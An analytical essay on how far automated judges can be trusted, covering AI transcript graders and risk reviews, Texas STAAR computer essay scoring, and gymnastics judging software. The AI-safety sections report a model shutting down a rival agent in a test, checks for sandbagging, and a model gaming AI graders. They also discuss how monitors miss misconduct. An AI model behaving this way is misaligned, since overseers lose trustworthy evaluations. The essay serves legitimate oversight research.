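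TASTE may also understate how well model judges would do in ordinary use. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, and model graders helped to cut these to three. By the time researchers saw the proposals, most of those a model could recognise as bad were gone, so the remaining differences are ones that models find hard to judge. The same judge might be more useful to a lab with many unsorted ideas.

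Results from other fields are mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. It also cites broader analyses that found AI has better taste in experiments than human experts.

### Whether the experts are right

All these percentages measure agreement, and the researchers could agree and still be wrong. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers' scores disagreed with the label. If the majority was right about those pairs, even a perfect judge could match the labels no more than 83% of the time.

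Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 32% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, didn't know of earlier work, or found the text confusing. More careful reading would fix most of these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings, and an experiment could eventually show who was right. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More information might not resolve these at all. (Nobody reports checking Fable 5's sorting against a person's, so the shares are rough.)

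The direct way to test the labels is to carry out both proposals in each pair and have people who don't know the label compare the results. The benchmark contains 50 proposals, each meant to take two people four months with a computing budget of at least $15,000 a month. Carrying them all out would take 33 person-years and at least $3 million in computing. A random sample of ten pairs would be affordable but too small to distinguish experts who are right 77% of the time from experts who are guessing. AI agents like the ones Chen and colleagues used could make the experiments much cheaper. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether a finished result mattered, and some of this research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet.

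A small episode in the paper suggests how uncertain such judgements are. In December 2025 the researchers took 40 proposals written by a model, picked the two they liked best and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship, without revealing that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Either the researchers or the people who ranked the last-placed proposal badly misjudged it, and nobody is likely to find out which, since projects ranked last don't normally go ahead. A lab that let a model choose its projects would have the same problem, because it would learn about the bad ideas the model accepted but not the good ones it turned down.

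### A model reads the transcripts

One of the withheld tests that Chen and colleagues' methods passed was Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, an "auditor" model plays the user over many turns with the model under test and invents the surroundings, such as an office with an email system. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model from 1 to 10 on a few dozen items, such as deceiving the user, sycophancy and acting to preserve itself. So even Chen and colleagues' measured result depends partly on a model's scores.

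For Bloom, a companion tool released in December 2025, Anthropic had people and 11 AI judges score the same 40 transcripts, which covered several behaviours. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. This level of agreement is good enough for saying which of two models is more sycophantic, but much less useful for finding a rare and serious act, because a judge could miss the one transcript in 40 that matters most and still rank the others well.

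The comparison also couldn't include misconduct that nobody had thought of. Petri's rubric has open-ended items that ask whether anything in a transcript is concerning or needs attention, and a capable judge may well use them to flag something unexpected. But a designer can't measure how often it does so, because there are no examples to count. A designer could partly make up for this by deleting one known kind of misconduct from the rubric and measuring how many examples of it the judge still catches through the open-ended items. If the judge caught 90% of deception cases with the deception item and 40% without it, it might also be missing many cases of other misconduct that the rubric doesn't list.

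New kinds of misconduct appear as people put models to new uses. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. A rubric written for conversations with a single user might well have no item for this behavior.

Grading more transcripts doesn't show what share of cases a judge misses. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a "lightweight" check in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, looking for refusals and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). If a judge flags nothing in a sample that size and catches every case, the true rate is very probably below 0.3%. If it catches only half, the limit is 0.6%, and if it catches one in ten, perhaps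 because nobody described the behaviour to it, the limit is 3%. Another 9,000 transcripts with nothing flagged would cut each limit to a tenth, but the developer still wouldn't know which limit applied.

The judge's independence is also in doubt when the same developer made both the judge and the model it grades, since related judges tend to share errors. Training can make this worse. If a developer trains a model on a judge's scores and then tests it with a similar judge, a good result may show only that the model learned to score well with that kind of judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a collection of early reactions, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

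### What METR saw and what it concluded

Anthropic uses this kind of evidence to assess how dangerous its models are. In its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low". According to ITmedia, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised it because of the models' behaviour in tests.

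METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October. It saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had also used non-public material in an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. That review drew on a non-public version of the report, along with public documents, outside research and METR's own measurements (METR 2026).

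METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz writes in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

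Those halves are compatible. A model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it can't, because it has no tendency to, or because somebody would stop it. Graded transcripts are mostly evidence about its tendencies, but METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models can't do, so it shouldn't be read as an endorsement of the grading. The argument from limited ability also gets weaker with every release, which makes judgments of catastrophic risk depend more on the transcripts.

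METR's doubt about detection matters because a verdict of "low" is weak evidence if the method would often give the same verdict when the risk is high. For example, if a method gives the verdict "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 54% sure that the risk is low after hearing that verdict. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous in this way to test the method on.

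In November, Anthropic kept its rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that such assessments come down to "vibes" even after the company has gathered a lot of data.

### One company in three roles

When a purchased judge goes wrong, the curator, designer and deployer can blame each other. Here Anthropic fills all three roles. It chooses the test scenarios and the transcripts for people to label, builds the judge and writes its rubric, and decides whether to release the model. There is little doubt that Anthropic should answer for anything the judge misses. But it also gains from a favourable verdict, and the people who would bear the consequences of a wrong one, potentially everybody, can't examine the evidence.

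Anthropic made its own rating worse and let a critical reviewer see unpublished material, which doesn't look like the conduct of a company hiding bad news. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Outside review can also change what the company publishes. After reviewing a different section of the February report, on automated research, METR (2026) issued a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

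But Anthropic decides how much of the evidence the public sees. It redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from a separate METR investigation of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions were redacted. Readers then have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. METR can fairly be held responsible for how it interpreted the evidence it saw, but not for evidence it was never shown, and it has no power to stop a release.

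An outside body can also write its own tests. For *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute built scenarios that simulate work inside an AI company. The institute works on this with Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent either, but the developer doesn't write the test. An outside group could test the transcript judges in a similar way. It could write and label a few hundred transcripts, including kinds of misconduct missing from the developer's rubric, keep them secret until the judge had scored them, and publish how many cases of misconduct the judge missed.

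## Computer scoring of school essays in Texas

School essays are easier to check than safety transcripts because thousands of people know how to mark them and a state can pay to have some marked twice. Texas does this every spring, and its figures show a good deal about which of an automated judge's mistakes people correct.

Pupils in Texas take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade (about age eight) until high school. Since 2023, state law has capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points, so pupils write much more than before. They wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began scoring most written answers by computer in December 2023.

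### How the engine learns to score

Each reading test has two short-answer questions, worth one and two points, and an essay worth ten. When people mark the essay, two markers each give up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, and the pupil's score is the sum of their marks.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of 9.7 million answers to the reading tests, explains how the scoring engine, built by Cambium Assessment, imitates these two scorers. The engine predicts a score from features of the writing, such as spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, and from features of meaning; it isn't an LLM judge. For each part of the essay score it has two models, one trained to predict the first scorer and one the second. Suppose each model gives a 60% chance that its scorer would award 1 point for conventions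 and a 40% chance of 2 points. The chance of a total of 2 is then 36%, of 3 is 48% and of 4 is 16%, so the engine awards 3.

Cambium trains the engine twice on each question, first on answers from an earlier test, usually a trial run of the question. A few days after the spring test closes, it retrains the engine on some of that spring's answers that people have already scored, and then rescores everything. The engine therefore doesn't have to score this year's pupils based on answers from two years ago.

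The agency told The Austin Chronicle that the engine is trained on 3,000 human-scored essays, but the numbers in the 2024 study vary widely. Cambium had 2,515 scored answers for retraining on the tenth-grade essay, 8,144 for the fourth-grade essay, and usually more for short answers. Only 70% of each set went into training the scoring models, or about 1,760 answers for the tenth-grade essay. The study also notes that the retraining answers, apparently those for the short-answer questions, were mostly ones on which two people had agreed, so the engine was trained on few of the answers that divide human scorers.

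### Which answers a person sees

The engine first checks whether an essay is blank, contains little more than "I don't know", has eight words or fewer, is mostly in Spanish, keeps repeating the same text, or takes at least 80% of its text from the passage or the question. If any of these is true, the essay gets zero and no person looks at it. (People score all the answers on the separate Spanish version of the test.) In spring 2024, about 10% of essays, or some 320,000, got zero this way. In third grade, the share was nearly 16%.

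Most of these zeros are probably right, but the study has no human scores to compare them with. Its figures also suggest that the random check described below skipped them, because the share of essays chosen at random was close to 10% of those left after the filter, rather than of all essays. Two earlier Texas Education Agency documents, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) and a letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), describe a more cautious system, in which the answers that people score include those with too few words or mostly copied text. But by the April 2024 tests, people saw only three of the nine kinds of unusual answer for which the engine has a code.

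An answer that passes the filter can go to a human scorer because it was picked at random, has one of those three codes, or left the engine with low confidence in its score. The human scorer doesn't see the engine's score and gives the final one. In spring 2024, people scored 28% of answers, slightly more than the 25% the agency had promised.

The confidence value comes from a separate statistical model. Cambium fits this model to a few hundred or a few thousand answers kept out of training, to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence go to a person. In 2024 the share was about 16%, because both the original engine and the retrained one could flag answers. The cut-off is a fixed share of answers rather than a threshold calibrated to reach a target rate of agreement, so the lowest tenth would go to people whether the engine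 scored 60% or 95% of the others correctly.

### How often the engine and people agree

The study compares the engine with people on the random sample and on the low-confidence answers. The essay figures here are averages over the eight grades, for the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6 once the two scorers' points are added:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers, engine and person give the same score | 87% | 73% |
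| Short answers, two people give the same score | 85% | 79% |
| Essays, engine matches the human total | 54% | 38% |
| Essays, engine is two or more points off | 10% | 18% |
| Essays, weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 0 to 6, a one-point miss counts a thirty-sixth as much as a six-point miss, so the engine can reach 0.88 while matching the human total on little more than half of the essays.

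On the random sample, every question met the state's standards. For short answers, the engine's exact agreement with human scorers could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the scorers' exact agreement with each other. For essays, weighted kappa had to reach 0.70. The engine wasn't harsher than the human scorers overall. Its average score for ideas was slightly higher than theirs on seven of the eight essays, and it gave fewer zeros for ideas on all eight, excluding zeros from the filter.

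On the low-confidence answers, the engine failed the same standards for most questions. The Texas Education Agency study acknowledges this poor performance and reasonably treats it as a sign that the confidence model picks out the right answers to escalate. These answers are also hard for people, whose exact agreement on essays was about 12 points lower than in the random sample. The engine did worst on conventions in the tenth-grade essay, where it was two or more points off on 30% of low-confidence answers. That essay also had the smallest training set, though with only eight essays to compare, this could be a coincidence.

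For the three codes that send an answer to a person, the study reports the scores that experts gave:

- One code marks answers made up largely of words that don't occur in the training answers. Experts gave 97% to 100% of them zero.
- Another marks essays where the two models' scores are more than a point apart, or where a very short essay has scored above the minimum. Experts gave these the full range of scores, and the share of zeros for ideas ran from 8% in third grade to 48% in sixth.
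- The last is for essays that the engine predicts a person would call unscorable. For most questions Cambium couldn't train this code at all, because people had marked too few answers as unscorable. It flagged 532 fourth-grade essays, and experts gave 51% of them at least a point for ideas.

The study suggests that people might not need to score answers with unfamiliar words in future, which would save work on about 65,000 answers a year. But of the 1,868 third-grade essays coded as having unfamiliar words, some 50 or 60 earned points for ideas, and their writers would presumably have got zero under this change.

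### The errors that stay

If about a fifth of the essays in the random sample had low-confidence scores, which fits the routing figures, the engine must have been two or more points off on roughly 7.5% of the others. Its score was final for nearly two million essays in spring 2024, so around 150,000 pupils would have received an ideas score at least two points away from the one human scorers would have given. These aren't all mistakes, because two pairs of human scorers would also differ by that much on some essays. But high confidence doesn't trigger a human review, and the only routine check on such essays is the random one, which replaces about one score in ten.

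The codes don't help much here, because they detect unfamiliar words and odd scores rather than unfamiliar ideas. A former scorer told The Austin Chronicle that 15 years ago a pupil could get full marks for a fantasy story. An essay that does something equally unexpected in everyday words and neat paragraphs might well get a confident score without being flagged, and that score could be too high or too low.

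### Sixty-four thousand requests

A school district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally given 58% of these, and people the other 42%.

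People gave the first score to only 28% of answers in 2024. If the share was similar in 2026, a human score was almost twice as likely as an engine score to be among those raised. Neither this comparison nor the engine's 58% share of raised scores measures how often people or the engine get scores wrong, because the engine passes the hard answers to people. In an invented example, 190 of every 1,000 answers are hard. People score all of those and 90 easy ones, and the engine scores the other 720, all easy. If a review raises 20% of hard scores and 5% of easy ones, regardless of who gave them, people account for 54% of the raised scores with 28% of the answers, even though they score exactly as well as the engine.

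About 21% of rescoring requests succeeded in 2026. That figure doesn't measure how often the original scores were wrong, because districts choose which tests to send, and they choose in different ways. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, asked several districts about their requests. Somerset sent four tests, and three scores went up. Northside used a statistical model to find schools where rescoring might raise scores. It sent 60 tests from one of them, and three pupils moved to a higher performance level. In Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 29% of the requests for grades 3 to 8 changed a score, compared with 8% of those for high school English.

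A review can also raise a score but not lower it. In the random sample, two people gave an essay the same mark for ideas 64% of the time. When two scorers differ, the second is as likely to give the higher mark as the lower one, so about 18% of essays would get a higher mark from a second scorer even if nothing had gone wrong the first time. A full essay score combines four such marks, so it would change more often still. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes an agency official who made a similar argument, attributing the changes to variability in evaluating writing and saying that districts mostly appeal scores that are likely to change.

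In 2025, Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent in. Careful scorers seldom differ by four points, so something probably went wrong with that year's third-grade scoring. The cause could have been the scoring engine, the first human scorers or the automatic zeros, which had been most common in third grade the year before.

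The state defends computer scoring mainly on cost and speed. The law gives it 21 days to report results, and it says that scoring everything by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. It also notes that reviews changed fewer than 0.5% of the written answers on reading tests in 2026. That figure is as weak a measure of accuracy as the 58%, because it divides the changes by all the answers, and the great majority were never reviewed. Districts requested rescoring for about 2% of reading tests. The random sample is much better evidence than the 0.5% or the 58%, and it supports the state on average scores but not on every essay.

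### "Ferst"

A separate review in 2026 covered all the answers to one kind of STAAR question, the kind that asks for a number, a word or a short phrase. A computer checks these answers against a key, without using the scoring engine. After the tests, content experts look for answers that deserve credit but aren't in the key. For example, an agency spokesman said that if the right answer was "first", the experts might decide to accept "ferst".

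A teacher would easily settle that case, but a key can list only the spellings somebody thought of. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that about 27,200 pupils gained credit, or 1.7% of the 1.6 million tests reviewed. That is twice as many as gained it through the districts' 64,489 requests. Nobody had to ask or pay for the review, and once the experts accepted an answer, everyone who had written it could get the credit. This isn't possible with essays, because hardly any two are the same.

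### University essays and the pull to the middle

The Texas engine is trained on thousands of marked answers to the same question. A lecturer who sets a new essay title every year has no such answers, which makes a general-purpose LLM judge attractive. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report, tested LLM judges on 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three UK universities had written for their degrees. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100, and the researchers combined the three marks and compared the result with the official mark.

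The combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official one for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Weighted kappa was 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively. Human essay markers often agree only moderately with each other too, and at Cambridge the models came close to that level of agreement. But the Cambridge result would have been a very poor guide to the models' performance at Manchester Metropolitan.

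All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave essays with an official mark of 75 several points less, and those with 50 several points more. Any second marker would do this to some extent, because an essay with a very high mark has often had some luck with its first marker. But a second human marker would still use the full range of marks, while the spread of the models' marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread. A model that halves every essay's distance from 60 turns a 76 into a 68, so the student misses a First, and a 36 into a 48, which turns a fail into a pass.

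The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt for each model. Some included the full marking criteria, and some included a description of the usual spread of marks and an instruction not to bunch marks together. Even the best version did not fix the problem. Combining the models did not fix it either, because they all shared it. The models' marks agreed with each other far more closely than with the human marks. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, features that had almost no connection with the human marks. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge (2026) that heavy use of such models "underestimates brilliance".

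Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes another study with the same result. Two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays, and they gave weak essays higher marks and strong essays lower marks than human markers did.

In the Texas random sample, the spread of the engine's scores for ideas was between 93% and 103% of the human spread. On the low-confidence essays, it fell as low as 73%. Training on marked answers to the same question therefore seems to remove most of the bunching, but the engine's scores still drift towards the middle when its confidence is low. Texas sends those essays to human scorers. The UK models had no equivalent safeguard, which students with strong or very weak essays needed most.

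### Who pays for a wrong score

The agency decides to use the engine, acts on its scores, and agreed with Cambium on which unusual answers people would see. Cambium builds the engine, and the validation study documents the company's own procedures. Texas teachers contribute by choosing the sample answers that define each score. The law also requires that an outside committee of testing experts find the tests valid and reliable. One member, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that the engine does better than a second human reader would, which is consistent with the results on the random sample.

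Districts have to find the remaining errors. They pay $50 for each test whose score doesn't go up, or roughly $2.5 million on the 2026 figures. This is small beside what the state says it saves, but it moves part of the cost of checking from the agency to the schools. Districts also have their own reasons for requesting reviews, because the scores determine the A-to-F rating of every school and district, and a school that fails for several years can lead the state to replace the elected school board. Northside looked for schools whose ratings might change, and North East sent nothing because it expected no benefit to scores or ratings. A pupil with a wrong score may never get a review if the school's rating isn't at risk.

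Pupils bear the consequences of the scoring. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, rescoring in 2025 raised 22 of 59 scores and changed seven fails to passes. The new scores, which arrived weeks after the end of term, let one pupil stay in a basketball class and another take an extra advanced course. Parents can ask for a review through the district, but the principal doubted that many of the school's mostly low-income families would risk $50 on one.

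A district that requests rescoring on time may still not get the results before the state publishes its school ratings. Arlington sent 4,370 requests in June 2025. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*, the agency told the district in late July that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of that summer's ratings. The state published the ratings in August anyway, and for about four months parents saw ratings that didn't include the rescored tests. Arlington appealed, and in December 38 of its schools received higher scores, with some schools' ratings rising from F to D.

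Five school districts sued the education commissioner in August 2024 to stop that year's ratings, and 28 more joined. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that they questioned the validity of test results produced since automated scoring began. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case in July 2025. It held that the commissioner was immune from the suit unless he had broken the law, and that the law doesn't specify whether people or machines must score the tests. The court required expert evidence, but the districts had offered only the doubts of experienced administrators. It added that successful rescores carried little weight because they show that two scorers disagreed, not which one was right.

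That last point is sound, but to show that the engine is unreliable, districts would need an expert with detailed scoring data, which the agency and its vendor hold. The districts had asked for some of that data, and a dissenting judge would have let them pursue a limited request, but the majority thought the request too broad. The majority also said that courts can decide only whether the rating system is legal, not whether it is wise or fair, so its ruling isn't a finding that the engine scores well.

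Since December 2025, under the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, people have automatically rescored essays at no charge when the pupil is one point short of the next level. A new law requires this from 2027–28, when, according to ESC Region 4's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), a new set of tests will replace STAAR. In Northside, automatic rescoring affected 23% of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

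This form of escalation depends on how much a point matters to the pupil, not on the engine's confidence, so it can catch high-confidence errors that the original rules miss. It also reaches pupils whose districts would never have asked for a review. But it doesn't cover a pupil who is three points short because the engine scored the essay four points too low. That pupil still depends on someone at school reading the essay, doubting the score and being willing to risk $50. Some districts have begun using the money they save on automatic reviews to request reviews of tests that are two points short.

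## Gymnastics elements missing from the rulebook

When Texas pupils write a spelling that isn't in the answer key, experts can add it after the test. Gymnastics judges also work from a list that is occasionally extended. The Code of Points gives every recognised element, such as a particular leap or somersault, a value from A (0.1 points) upwards. These values make up most of a gymnast's difficulty score, while a separate panel deducts points for faults in execution. When a gymnast invents an element, it isn't on the list.

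Since 2017, the international federation World Gymnastics (formerly FIG) and the Japanese company Fujitsu have been developing the Judging Support System, an automated judge that identifies elements from video.

### From cameras to a named element

Early versions of the judging system aimed two million laser pulses a second at the gymnast. According to *An AI Revolution in Sports Scoring Technology*, the software sometimes identified the moving rings and cables as part of the gymnast's arms, and the resulting figure didn't look much like a person. The current version uses video from four cameras, or eight for the floor exercise.

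World Gymnastics' *AI Description* divides the work into two stages. First, a neural network finds the gymnast's joints in the images and locates each one in space. Then rules that programmers have written from the Code's definitions split the movement into basic motions and identify an element as a combination of them.

The Hindorff and the Shang, two elements on the uneven bars, show how this might work. In both, the gymnast circles the high bar with her hips clear of it, lets go, flies over it and catches it again. Her legs are apart in flight in a Hindorff, while in a Shang they are together and her body is folded at the hips. The program therefore has to tell the two apart by the angles of her legs and hips in the air. Finding where one motion ends and the next begins can be harder. Fujitsu's developers started with the pommel horse because they expected it to be easy, but gymnasts perform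 several moves on it while continuously circling.

MIT Technology Review's *How AI is changing gymnastics judging* (2024) reported that the developers had trained the system on video of 8,000 routines. Fujitsu said the system could recognise about 2,000 elements and matched a human's identification about 90% of the time. The federation did not yet consider it ready for connections between elements on the beam or for dance elements on the floor.

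Neither Fujitsu nor the federation seems to have published a newer rate of agreement. If the 90% applied equally to every element and the disagreements were independent, the system would agree with a person on all eight elements of a routine only 43% of the time. The system may be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

The number of elements is less clear. Bermudez, in *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics*, puts it at more than 800 in November 2026, well under half the earlier figure. The system probably hasn't lost that many elements. One entry in the Code can cover tucked, piked and stretched versions of the same somersault, so the total depends on whether someone counts entries or versions.

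The system's measurements have had one recent outside check. EssentiallySports' *World Gymnastics President Makes Alarming AI Statement* describes a comparison with laboratory motion-capture equipment, in which nine female college gymnasts performed split leaps. The system's figures for the widest split were 1.1 degrees too high on average. The error is small, but a leap that reached 179.5 degrees could pass where the Code requires 180.

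### An element with no entry

Under the men's rules in FIG's *Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), the gymnast or coach must give written notice of a new element to the president of the Superior Jury, the panel that supervises the competition. They must do so at least 24 hours before podium training, the rehearsal on the competition equipment. The gymnast is entitled to a written difficulty rating before the competition starts.

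According to EssentiallySports, the federation's technical committee then reviews a video and gives the element a provisional value from A (0.1 points) to J (1.0 points). The gymnast must perform it at an international competition without a major fault. After a final review, the element can take the gymnast's name.

FIG's *Newsletter N° 01* (2026) lists six new women's elements from 2025, with a one-line description of each and links to videos. One is by Yihan Zhang of China, who performed the same circle and flight as a Hindorff or a Shang, but with her body stretched. Her element is now number 2.706, valued at G (0.7 points).

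Not every new element is named after the gymnast who performs it. Ana Barbosu of Romania performed a new leap on floor, but its A value was too low for it to carry her name, according to Gymnastics Now's *International Gymnastics Federation approves 9 new elements for the Code of Points*. New elements can also take years to enter the Code. Toth (2025), in *Table of Named Elements*, records an element that the Jordanian gymnast Ahmad Abu Al Saoud performed in 1994. It first appeared in the Code in 2009 and received his name in 2019.

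A new element is therefore a new case that competent people can decide, and they normally set its value before the gymnast competes with it. The Judging Support System can still help when the element is first performed, by finding the gymnast's joints and measuring the angles. It could have shown whether Zhang's body was straight as she crossed the bar, but it could not have identified the element, because it had no entry for it.

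World Gymnastics doesn't explain in its description what the system reports when a gymnast performs an element that isn't in the rulebook. It might report that it found no element, which would do little harm, since the officials already know that a new one is coming. It might instead report the nearest listed element, perhaps a Shang, which would be worse because it would look like any other result.

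Nobody seems to have published a test of how automated judges handle elements missing from the rulebook. In *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, Allen, Fenton and Parry found "very little literature" evaluating the system at all, one reason they interviewed coaches, judges and gymnasts about it. Willem Standaert of the University of Liège, who has studied AI-assisted gymnastics judging, warned in 2026 that the technology could struggle with skills it hasn't been trained to recognise. His expectation is reasonable, but he gave no measurements.

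Fujitsu could test this fairly easily by deleting the rules for the six elements from 2025, or for any others it has on video, and counting how often the system reported nothing and how often it reported the wrong element. The same recordings would show whether the first stage works on unfamiliar positions. The neural network learned to find joints from existing routines, so it may place them less accurately when a body takes a shape those routines didn't contain.

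Once an element is on the list, written rules have an advantage over an automated judge that learns everything from examples. Zhang may be the only person who performs her element, so there would be very little video to learn from. With written rules, a programmer could presumably reuse those for the circle, release and catch, and write a new one for the stretched flight. An element with a motion found nowhere else in the Code would take more work. World Gymnastics doesn't say how soon after listing an element Fujitsu adds it to the system.

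### Stretched, piked or tucked

At the World Championships in Rotterdam in October 2026, several gymnasts complained because their body positions fell between two entries in the Code, even though their vaults were already listed.

Carlos Yulo of the Philippines, an Olympic champion, received 5.2 points for a vault that is worth 5.6 in the piked position, with the body folded at the hips and the legs straight. Harry Hepworth of Britain lost the same four tenths on the same vault. He told the BBC that he had bent his legs on the half twist to prepare for landing, and that the AI had detected this and classed the position as tucked.

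Ellie Black of Canada lost 0.6 in both qualification and the final because the judges treated her stretched vault as piked. According to EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal*, she finished fifth with an average of 13.966 over two vaults. The downgrade lowered that average by 0.3. The winner was 0.5 ahead, so Black would not have won without the downgrade, though she might have moved up.

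These are the athletes' own accounts, and they don't establish that the system caused the downgrades. A commentator noted a slight angle at Black's hips throughout the vault, so the judges may have been right under the current rules. But Black thought the vault was better than the ones she had performed at the 2024 Olympics, which counted as stretched. She said that judges now assess the position differently and use Fujitsu's system to measure the hips.

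Part of the difficulty is that the rules were written for people watching at full speed. According to the February 2026 newsletter, a double somersault off the bars counts as stretched if the gymnast holds the stretched position for "the majority" of the movement from horizontal, with her stomach facing down, to upside down. The dismount is then worth a D (0.4). Otherwise it counts as piked and is worth a C (0.3). A judge can apply this rule by eye, but a programmer has to decide how straight a stretched body must be and for what fraction of the frames.

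Standaert gives the example of a leg that a judge calls straight and a computer measures at 179 degrees. allAfrica's *AI is Coming to Olympic Judging* makes the related objection that AI can demand more precision than human bodies can achieve. These problems arise when someone applies an exact instrument to a rule that has no exact limit. A stated tolerance would solve much of this. The women's list already has one for Luo Li's element on the bars, which allows a deviation of up to 30 degrees.

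World Gymnastics has begun to publish such limits in its *Element Recognition Criteria*. A six-person working group prepares the criteria, and the presidents of the women's and men's technical committees give final approval, so there are named people who answer for the limits. But the federation uses data from the system to develop the criteria, so any consistent error in Fujitsu's measurements could end up in the standard as well as in the verdict.

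### Two reviews and no record

World Gymnastics states in *Judging Support System (JSS)* that the system "does not make official judging decisions". Until recently, officials consulted it only when a gymnast challenged a difficulty score or when a judge and a supervisor disagreed significantly. People passed disputed cases to the machine, the reverse of the usual escalation, and the Superior Jury decided whether to use it.

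The 2023 World Championships in Antwerp were the first at which the system covered all ten apparatus (six for men and four for women). Tin Srbić of Croatia challenged his score of 14.500 in the high bar final. After a review with the system, his score rose by 0.2, enough for a silver medal. He had probably already secured the one remaining individual Olympic place, because his rival for it had fallen.

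Clay Mason Stephens of Australia gained much more from the review, which raised his score by more than three points. The judges had missed some of the elements in his pommel horse routine and penalised it as too short.

Both reviews corrected human errors, and the one in Mason Stephens's case was very large, but they are weak evidence that the system is accurate. An ordinary video replay might also have revealed the missing elements, and nobody knows how many other reviews used the system or how they ended. Score sheets did not record inquiries or whether anyone had consulted the system. Senior judges couldn't tell MIT Technology Review's reporter exactly how often they had used it in Antwerp, and Srbić didn't know whether it had played a part in his review.

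Steve Butcher, a former FIG sport director who now works with Fujitsu on element recognition, pointed out that athletes in other sports don't learn the details of judges' deliberations either. That is fair about deliberations, but recording that officials used a particular instrument would not reveal what they said to each other. Butcher also said that athletes should have received a link showing how the system had judged their routines. The Finnish gymnast Kaia Tanskanen and her coach told the magazine they had received nothing.

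The federation has since begun using the system when scores are first decided. At the 2025 championships in Jakarta, supervisors on two apparatus tried it. On women's floor, the supervisor could use it to review elements before submitting the difficulty score. The women's technical committee found this valuable and recommended it for every apparatus. In Rotterdam, supervisors had access to it on all ten.

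Kommersant's *По телам их узнаете их* reports that people still made the decisions in Rotterdam, but the change matters for anyone trying to trace a verdict. In 2023, the system had no effect on undisputed scores, whereas in Rotterdam it could have influenced any score. A gymnast who challenged a downgrade there might have been asking the Superior Jury to look again at the measurements that led to it.

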